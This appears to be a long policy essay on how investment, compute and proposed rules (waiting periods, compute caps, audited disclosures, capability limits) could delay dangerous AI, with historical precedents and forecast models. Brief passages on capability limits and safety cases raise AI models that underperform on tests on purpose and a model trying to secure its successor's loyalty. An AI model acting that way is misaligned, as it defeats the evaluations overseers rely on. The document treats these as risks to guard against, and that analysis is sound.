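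In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments that might create dangerous microbes. Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. American government guidelines followed in 1976. The work promised scientific fame and, before long, money. American regulators approved human insulin made with the technique in 1982.

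This is the closest of Sharpe's examples to pacing, because the biologists wanted to continue and accepted a delay to make the work safer. But the delay for most experiments was well under a year. The biologists were a small profession that relied heavily on public grants, and they had no investors expecting a return on hundreds of billions of dollars. They also had a good idea of what safety required, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. AI developers who paused for seven months would not have a comparable list of precautions to adopt.

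Biological weapons are a closer match for the military side of AI, though the ban on them failed seriously in one case. The United States ended its offensive program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and has helped make them disreputable. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while expanding a vast secret program. Much of that work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, and continued until around the end of the Soviet Union.

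The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty even though the incentives to cheat were weaker than they would be with AI. Sharpe notes that biological weapons offered no direct economic benefit and that governments had more effective weapons. AI, by contrast, offers both money and military power. AI chips and methods, like biology lab equipment, can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, and Sharpe expects an AI agreement to be much harder to verify than a limit on missile silos. A ban on advanced AI that relied on trust, as this treaty did, would probably fail too.

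One country's restraint can fail even if that country keeps to it. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan turned away from firearms. According to Dafoe, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had largely lost the skill. Historians dispute how complete the loss was. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and Japan could not resist him. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

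Maas counts Japan among his successful cases of restraint, while Dafoe uses it to show how competition wins. Both readings are fair, because Japan delayed modern weapons by more than two centuries but eventually adopted them. It could wait that long because it was an island and hard to invade. A country that gave up advanced AI alone would have less protection, since software crosses the sea easily and rivals might pull ahead in years instead of centuries. If all the capable countries gave it up together, they would not have to fear a more advanced outside power like the one Perry represented, and their main worry would be a secret violation like the Soviet Biopreparat program.

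Lovely takes his hope from a different precedent, the Nuclear Freeze movement, which campaigned in the 1980s for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Obsolete credits the movement with getting President Reagan to change his position on arms control, and Lovely says this helped convince him that stopping AI is "ambitious, but eminently achievable". The campaign is good evidence that public pressure can change a government's policy within a few years. But both superpowers already had enough weapons to deter an attack, so a freeze would have left each of them secure. Giving up advanced AI means forgoing an advantage that nobody has yet and that each side fears the other will get.

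Sharpe is more cautious than his title suggests. He doesn't think a pause on all frontier AI is feasible now. He would rather have governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a global pause, and have developers build AI that is autonomous, general or highly intelligent but never all three. He admits he doesn't know how to keep enough companies and countries from building the dangerous kind anyway. He also notes that many of the successful agreements date from 1963 to 1975, when conditions may have been unusually favorable. However, an agreement on AI would only have to last until people knew how to align the systems it prohibited.

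## How investment and computing power set the date

Treaties and research bans are rare, but companies decide every quarter how much to spend on AI. Those decisions already move T_C, although an executive who approves a data center is usually thinking about customers and rivals rather than T_C.

### From money to a more capable model

Executives set the budget for computing power, and investors finance it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other infrastructure. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion of that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

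Investors can slow this down. On October 30, technology companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending. That quarter, four of the five big spenders spent more cash on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. A company can't do that for long without borrowing or selling shares, which gives lenders and shareholders some influence over T_C.

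Suppliers largely determine how fast the money becomes working computers. The head of the chip designer Nvidia said supply meets only about 70 percent of demand, Bao and Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom chip, said land, power and buildings will determine when the new capacity is ready. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

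Once the chips are running, the leaders of an AI company divide them among serving customers, training new models and running experiments. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and researchers can predict the improvement fairly well. Experiments lead to better methods, which produce the same capability with less compute. According to studies cited in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Experiments take up most of the research compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that training accounts for about a tenth of it, based on an estimate of how OpenAI used its chips in 2024.

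Better models then speed up the research. Managers decide how much of the work to hand over to the models. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, which suggests that its managers have handed over a good deal. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips.

Developers have increased the compute they use to train leading models four- to fivefold a year, according to an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Their spending is growing much more slowly. If spending rises 84 percent a year and each dollar buys 27.5 percent more compute each year (Epoch AI's default figure for chip improvement), the compute they buy grows about 2.3-fold a year. A developer can still increase its training compute fourfold by running chips for longer, or by taking them from its other work or from competitors. But it can't do this forever,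 which is one reason to expect slower growth.

### How slower growth in compute would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how such a slowdown would affect the time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI progress. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete in 50% of attempts. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

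An AI with a long time horizon may still be unable to do a whole job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks it uses are tidier than most real work and need little background knowledge. No particular time horizon marks the capability threshold, but a model that can finish a month's work alone is plausibly closer to it than one that can finish only an hour's.

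OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially over this period, at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues explain the connection with a small model. The time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by a factor, A, for the quality of methods:

Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful training. Progress in methods depends in turn on the compute available for experiments, E. Two numbers govern this relationship: λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, progress in methods settles at a steady rate too:

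growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments get constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute.

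In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. A month of work, about 160 hours, is a little over six doublings from GPT-5's time horizon. Counting from August 2025, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2029 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in late 2032 if it doubled every 14.

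The model works only if γ stays roughly constant as compute increases. Whitfill and colleagues checked this using two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models vary in size but were trained with the same methods, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred time horizons from scores on other tests.

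A single value of γ fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 91 percent of the variation that remained after Whitfill and colleagues allowed for differences between model families and tests. The largest models did somewhat worse than this fit predicted. This may be because Meta trained its large and small models on the same amount of data, whereas the developers of the other models METR has tested probably used more data for larger models. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95 percent. Whitfill and colleagues consider the result consistent with their model but not decisive, since it rests on two model families.

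The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and on the assumption that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI then reaches month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would have if the old trend had continued. For AI that completes such tasks 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them must happen after the slowdown begins.

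Whitfill and colleagues call this scenario illustrative, and the delay is sensitive to γ. Results for the largest Llama and Qwen models tentatively suggest that γ falls as compute increases. If it does, AI's ability to complete even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. As recently as February, the company told investors to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The projected bill is now $856 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. A bigger total doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the model depends on how fast compute grows each year. A company could spend far more in 2027 and 2028 and then stop increasing its budget.

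Financial analysts expect something similar across the industry. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the companies with the largest data centers rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying close to that level until 2030. Forecasts this far ahead deserve limited trust. Expected 2026 spending by the four companies that Fitzgerald follows rose from a little over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion by October.

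### Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

Whitfill and colleagues' most important assumption is that a shortage of compute for experiments, rather than a shortage of researchers, limits progress in methods. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra chips. If one began, their forecast would no longer apply.

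In an appendix, they also account for human researchers, using an estimate for OpenAI in which labor contributes about two-thirds of the research input and compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Including researchers in the calculation makes little difference because OpenAI's staff has been growing only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

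The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than a human staff. Suppose AI did all the research labor, and the number of AI researchers a company could run rose in proportion to its compute and to the efficiency of its software. Better methods would then let the company run more researchers, who would find still better methods. Under the appendix's equation, this process accelerates without more chips only if labor's share multiplied by λ/β is greater than 1. The OpenAI estimates give 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so on those estimates it would not accelerate without more chips.

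On those numbers, progress would still depend on compute, but methods would improve at about 2.6 times the growth rate of compute, compared with 0.95 times in the original model. The estimates are rough, however, and if λ/β were 1.5 instead of 0.95, the product would reach 1.

The 2026 evidence counts against the simplest version of the assumption, that extra research labor makes no difference. METR thinks AI itself caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. But AI companies were adding chips rapidly during the same period, so the speed-up does not show that research can accelerate without more chips. To test that, someone would have to observe a company whose AI researchers kept improving while its compute stayed the same.

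The forecast's dates have held up less well than its model. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January and estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI would go from GPT-5's time horizon to month-long tasks by about October 2027, so a slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to delay them. METR can't yet confirm that the faster trend has continued, because its current tasks don't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

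### A model in which investment is a choice

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues took spending from OpenAI's projections and calculated the resulting dates. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calculates spending instead of taking it as an input.

In GATE, an imaginary planner continually divides the world's output among household consumption, AI chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner aims to make a typical household as well off as possible over time. More compute and better software let AI do more kinds of work, which increases output and gives the planner more to invest.

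Epoch AI assumes that AI needs a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for better software, before it can do every job. The default is about 60 billion times as much as the largest training run had used by the start of 2025, and Epoch AI considers amounts thousands of times smaller or larger plausible. The date is a result of the planner's choices rather than an assumption, because AI can do every job once the planner's investments have produced enough computing power and good enough software.

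The planner can't get an early date just by spending more, because building chips faster makes each one more expensive. Epoch AI sets this extra cost much higher than for ordinary factories, partly because a new chip factory typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production.

GATE can calculate how far spending would fall if investors began to doubt that AI will ever do most jobs. Whitfill and colleagues would have to guess, because their model takes a spending trend as an input. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) ran a simulation in which the planner faced an even chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and research was also less rewarding. Initial investment in AI fell from 24 percent of world output to 15 percent. Users can also add taxes on chips or limits on large training runs to GATE.

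The disadvantage is that the planner spends far more than companies do. Potlogea and Ho report that the best investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 60 times what the companies in Vanguard's figures spent that year. They don't know exactly why the gap is so large. Companies may expect to capture only part of AI's benefits or fear future regulation, and the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

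GATE is also a poor guide to T_C because its single planner gains from automation but faces no risk of catastrophe and no rivals, so it never has a safety reason to wait or a competitive reason to rush. Actual spending plans are therefore a better basis for forecasting a date. Sarma and colleagues count them among the few inputs with real predictive value, because investors who are wrong lose money. GATE is more useful for showing how strongly the date depends on what investors expect to earn.

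### What is hard to change quickly

If a company stopped buying chips, around 40 percent of its stock would remain after three years, based on Epoch AI's assumption that about 30 percent of chips wear out or become obsolete each year. Better software would make the remaining chips more useful, whereas better chip designs help only those who buy new chips. If software kept improving at its historical rate, the chips left after one year would do 1.2 to 1.9 times as much work as the original stock did. That growth would probably fade, because the historical rate depended on having more compute for experiments every year.

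Published methods are even harder to withdraw, because researchers already know them and any developer with enough chips can use them. A company can keep its next discovery secret, but that mainly slows its rivals.

Contracts are easier to change than their size suggests. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates OpenAI's known agreements would cost up to $614 billion by 2030 if everything went to plan. But payments generally fall due as data centers open, so delays or cancellations would postpone or reduce them.

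A decision today to build a new chip factory would have little effect on the supply of chips before late 2028, which is too late to matter if T_C is in 2027.

The quickest decision to change is how a company uses the chips it already has. Its leaders can shift chips between serving customers and research without building anything, though taking them from customers gives up revenue. With T_C a year or two away, that choice could move the date more than any new investment.

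## How far proposed limits would move the date

A company could postpone its own date without giving up any chips by waiting before it uses a new model for research, starting its next training run later, giving researchers a smaller share of its compute, or stopping at an agreed level of capability. Forecasters estimate that the first three would delay the date by anywhere from two days to about a year. These estimates come from computer models of AI progress, since nobody has yet observed the effect of any of these measures.

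Amodei's November essay, which prompted several of the estimates, outlines a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also limit how far AI could take over the work of improving AI, and it would control the pace of frontier development more generally. The first three parts would delay T_C only if a bad result led the government to block a model, which Amodei thinks it should have the power to do. The last two would delay T_C directly.

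### Waiting periods

A waiting period bars a company from using its newest model to improve later models for a set number of days. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to distinguish the routine help that models already give researchers from models building their own successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which will apply to each new model that "advances the frontier".

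Researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so how much the wait slows them depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and that each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. A 60-day wait would keep researchers one model behind, so work that would have taken ten months would take twelve. If each model made research 50 percent faster, the same work would take fifteen months. The actual delay would be somewhat longer in both cases, because slower research would also delay each later model.

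Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would fully automate AI research, by about two months. It would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work, by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, Lifland's estimates are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

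These results are consistent because they measure delays to different endpoints. A rule that slows research adds to the delay for as long as it applies. It also adds more delay once AI is improving quickly, because a 60-day-old model is then further behind the newest one. The delay to superintelligence should therefore be the longest and the delay to automated AI research the shortest. But Gould and Bostock's result does little to confirm Lifland's, because both depend on the same model of AI progress.

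Lifland calls his main assumptions generous. He assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, even small ones, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid such a rule by making many small upgrades. To prevent this, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small upgrades eventually add up to a model that has to wait too.

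Under annawang's rule, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact contents, and the waiting period would start that day. The company could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The minimum would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. An auditor could release a model early in an emergency, for example to respond to another model that was already causing damage.

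Developers could keep training the model while it waited. annawang considered forbidding this but thought that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and that unused research ideas would pile up. Allowing training keeps the rule practical but limits the delay, because developers can spend the whole wait improving their next model.

A waiting period would also have to cover AI research done by outside contractors or with competitors' models. Otherwise, a company could get around it by selling a contractor access to its new model and getting the results back, or by doing its own research with a competitor's newer model.

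A much longer wait would have a larger effect. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then normally get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society some warning. The rule would also burden companies little if AI never sped up research much, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it.

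Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so it can postpone T_C only while Anthropic is ahead, and by no more than its lead over the next company. Amodei hopes competitors will copy such practices. When people choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race toward superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even the best practices in the second race are far from adequate.

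### Delayed training runs

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. No incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

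Lifland's modeling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because Anthropic's researchers keep working. They can run experiments on the chips that the training run would have used and keep improving models that have already been pretrained. When the new run starts in January, it will use any better methods they have found by then. Training may also use only a small part of a company's research compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it used about a tenth of OpenAI's in 2024.

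Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. If Anthropic launched a model six weeks late, it could lose much of its lead, and some customers with it. But T_C depends on how quickly methods improve as well as on when one training run begins.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training as it would have anyway. Another commenter pointed out that, according to the essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow its progress more than the late start does, but Lifland's estimate covers only the late start.

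A rule that delayed training runs everywhere would have the same weakness. Researchers would accumulate better methods that nobody had yet used in a full training run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang. Progress could jump when the government approved the run, and in the meantime other developers could learn or steal the methods. Lifland concludes that a rule has to slow research as well as training.

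### Caps on research compute

The largest estimated delay comes from limiting how much compute a company may use for capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15 percent. They roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

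In their example of a company without a cap, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research. Another 2 percent serves customers whose conversations the company then uses for training, for a total of 66 percent. Serving other customers takes 17 percent, and the rest goes to safety research and misuse checks or sits idle. Under a cap, most of the compute taken from capability research would go to serving customers.

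How much a cap would slow research depends on how far extra labor can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research compute from 66 percent to 15 percent of total compute leaves 23 percent of the original amount. With the same labor, software progress would slow to 0.23^0.45, or about half, of its former speed. But AIs that do research also run on the company's chips, so the cap would apply to them too. If AIs did all the research and their labor fell in the same proportion, progress would slow to 23 percent of its former speed.

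On those figures, a year of progress would take between two and a little over four years. A cap would probably achieve less than that, because it limits the share of compute used for research, not the amount. If the company's total compute grew 2.3-fold a year, the rate at which the biggest spenders' purchases are growing, then after about 21 months 15 percent of the new total would equal 66 percent of the old one. The cap would also help pay for some of this growth, since it would leave the company more compute to serve customers. To keep research slow, regulators would have to lower the percentage every year or limit the amount instead.

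METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more chips, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If he is right, caps would achieve more than they would if METR's guess were correct, and waiting periods would achieve less because they restrict only AI's contribution.

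In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, AI Futures Project forecasters elifland and romeo (2026) compare caps on AI R&D compute with waiting periods, which they call deployment lags. They rate caps as about equally good or slightly better, and would prefer to combine the two if politics allowed. A cap slows research at once, whereas a wait has its greatest effect later, when new models are improving fastest. They consider the choice close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

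Some proposals would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, which would not necessarily delay T_C. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that the effect depends on where that compute comes from. Dangerous capabilities arrive later if a company takes it from capability research, but if the company takes it from serving customers, they arrive on the same date as before, with more safety research done by then.

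The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal avoids this problem by setting two minimums, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The project assumes the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent for capability research would. Setting the minimum for customers at 100 percent would amount to a pause. The project thinks the American government could impose this with almost no preparation, because it is simple to state and check. Even then, companies could keep making their existing models cheaper to run.

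### Checking how companies use their chips

A cap requires somebody to know what each chip is doing. Larsen and Dean's answer is a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular public report of how a company divides its compute. In the longer version that they published under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours, and the code and data involved.
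2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and classifies each job as capability work or other work, using AI for some of the sorting and people for the rest.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its likely errors and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects, perhaps 30, that it did not count as capability work.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

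Classifying the research is the hardest part. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline. For example, researchers who learn to find mistakes in training data might use the method to remove dangerous material, but it would probably also make the next model more capable. A company that wanted to do more capability research could call such projects safety research without lying, because its employees could give themselves the benefit of the doubt each time.

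Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so an auditor can't read them to check whether a supposed customer is really doing AI research for the company. The company could also rent chips through someone else and leave them out of the report.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under a cap. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent could really be using 21 percent. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would be about 16 percent faster than the cap intended, so most of the slowdown would remain. They also want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial reports.

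To avoid having to judge what counts as safety research, the AI Futures Project also suggests making companies publish the research they do with their safety budget. A company that used this budget for capability research would fund the work alone and then have to share the results with all its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The project therefore suggests starting at 5 percent of compute, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities.

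Waiting periods need similar checks because, as Lifland argues, a company could obey the rule on the chips auditors can see while running its newest model on chips hidden from them.

### Limits on capability

Limits on compute and waiting times only indirectly control how capable AI becomes, which is what matters. A government could limit capability directly, or AI companies could agree on a limit. The limit would rise only after companies had shown that they had adequate safeguards for the next level of capability.

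A limit of this kind requires a way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a 10 percent chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a 20 percent chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity's advantage is that it is a single number and takes little compute to calculate.

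However, developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

Regulators could combine many tests instead, as the AI Futures Project suggests, and keep some of them secret. Companies might then train their models to do badly on purpose. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

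A capability limit has no set duration. If safeguards took six months to develop, the limit would delay the next capability level by up to six months, and if they took ten years, by up to ten years. In principle, this is what the argument for a deadline requires, because T_C could not come before T_A. In practice, whether this holds depends on who decides that the safeguards are adequate, and on what evidence.

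The usual proposal is a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Amodei wants to block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project earlier described a similar system as its ideal, but one needing more preparation than a cap. Under that system, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The project calls that enormously high, noting that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

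Safety cases have two advantages over a fixed cap. Because they limit risk, they would slow companies most when the danger is greatest, whereas most of the time gained by a fixed cap comes while AI is still fairly weak. They would also reward companies for reducing the danger in ways other than slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to secure its successor's loyalty could withdraw that model, which would help more than running it on fewer chips.

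By December, the project opposed using safety cases to pace AI development for now. It had already warned that companies would press assessors for favorable results, and that a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Lifland prefers compute caps. He thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given how little anyone knows about assessing these risks, but he still wants the government to be able to block a model. A cap is cruder but applies equally to everyone, and cheating is easier to prove. Amodei's approach is better if assessors can recognize a dangerous model in time. If they can't, a cap still delays every model, including the ones they would have wrongly approved.

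### Comparing the estimates

| Measure | Start | Endpoint | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | November 2026 | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | The wait stays in force throughout |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Throughout takeoff | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | The wait stays in force throughout |
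| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | During takeoff | Superintelligence | 37 days | Research continues with the best model already in use |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | The wait applies to every improvement |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | January 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 3.5–5 months | The wait applies to every improvement |
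| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | During takeoff | Superintelligence | 126 days | Research continues with the best model already in use |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Companies can't disguise capability research |

Every row in the table comes from the AI Futures Project or its model, so one mistake could affect them all. The project's forecasters expect AI to speed up research a great deal in 2027. If the speedup is smaller than they expect, AI arrives later and a waiting period delays it by less, because a two-month-old model is then nearly as useful as a new one. Lifland's figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions.

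The delays in the rows can't be added together. A company under a cap improves its models more slowly, so its researchers lose less by working with an older model. A cap and a 60-day wait would probably delay AI by more than the cap alone, but by less than the sum of their separate delays.

Amodei hoped in September that pacing would add a year or two. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add much less than that. Of the measures with an estimate, only the cap would add at least a year, and it depends more than the others on auditors being able to tell capability research from everything else.

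The January start date is also optimistic. Nobody has passed a law that could take effect then, and in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one has worked out what pacing would involve, though he expects governments to try it soon. A later start leaves less research to slow down. Suppose a 60-day wait became law in July 2027, two months before AI could replace the best human researchers. If each new model makes research 20 percent faster, as in the earlier example, those two months of work would take 2.4 months, delaying the milestone by about 12 days.

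## Whether a delay would last

The estimates for waiting periods and compute caps apply to the companies that obey those rules. T_C moves by the same amount only if no other developer reaches the capability threshold in the meantime.

A delay that covers every leading developer can also end early if the agreement behind it collapses. Even if the agreement holds, developers may build up an overhang, a stock of chips and methods they can't use yet, and make up the lost time when the delay ends.

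### Rivals who keep going

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from copying the Americans, and after a halt there would be less and less left to copy. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they distill American models, which means training their own models on the output of better ones.

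Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses this as an equation:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap that copying closes each month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader advances one step a month. The follower is six steps behind and keeps pace by gaining 0.2 steps a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as it gets closer, because copying adds less. With three steps to go, copying adds only 0.4 steps a month. The follower catches up after about 12 months, twice its original six-month lag.

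Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's two estimates, using a lead of six months. The estimates are consistent only if China gets about 81 percent of its progress from copying, a share that nobody has measured directly. If China relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

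Slowing the leader also slows a follower that copies it. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. In the extreme case, the leader takes 47 months instead of 18 to get from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. That would leave the leader no time to react if anything went wrong. The long delay lowers the model's chance of a catastrophe only from 80 percent to 72 percent, because the follower's safety research is less productive.

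Theft would shorten all these delays. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined government, so if they race ahead, China might soon steal the models they build. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that slowed down while improving its security could end up with a larger lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to China's catch-up time, while slowing China's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Anthropic has argued that enforcing export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

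### The American advantage in compute

Measuring the American lead in months may understate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important advantage is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, enough to do research roughly 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

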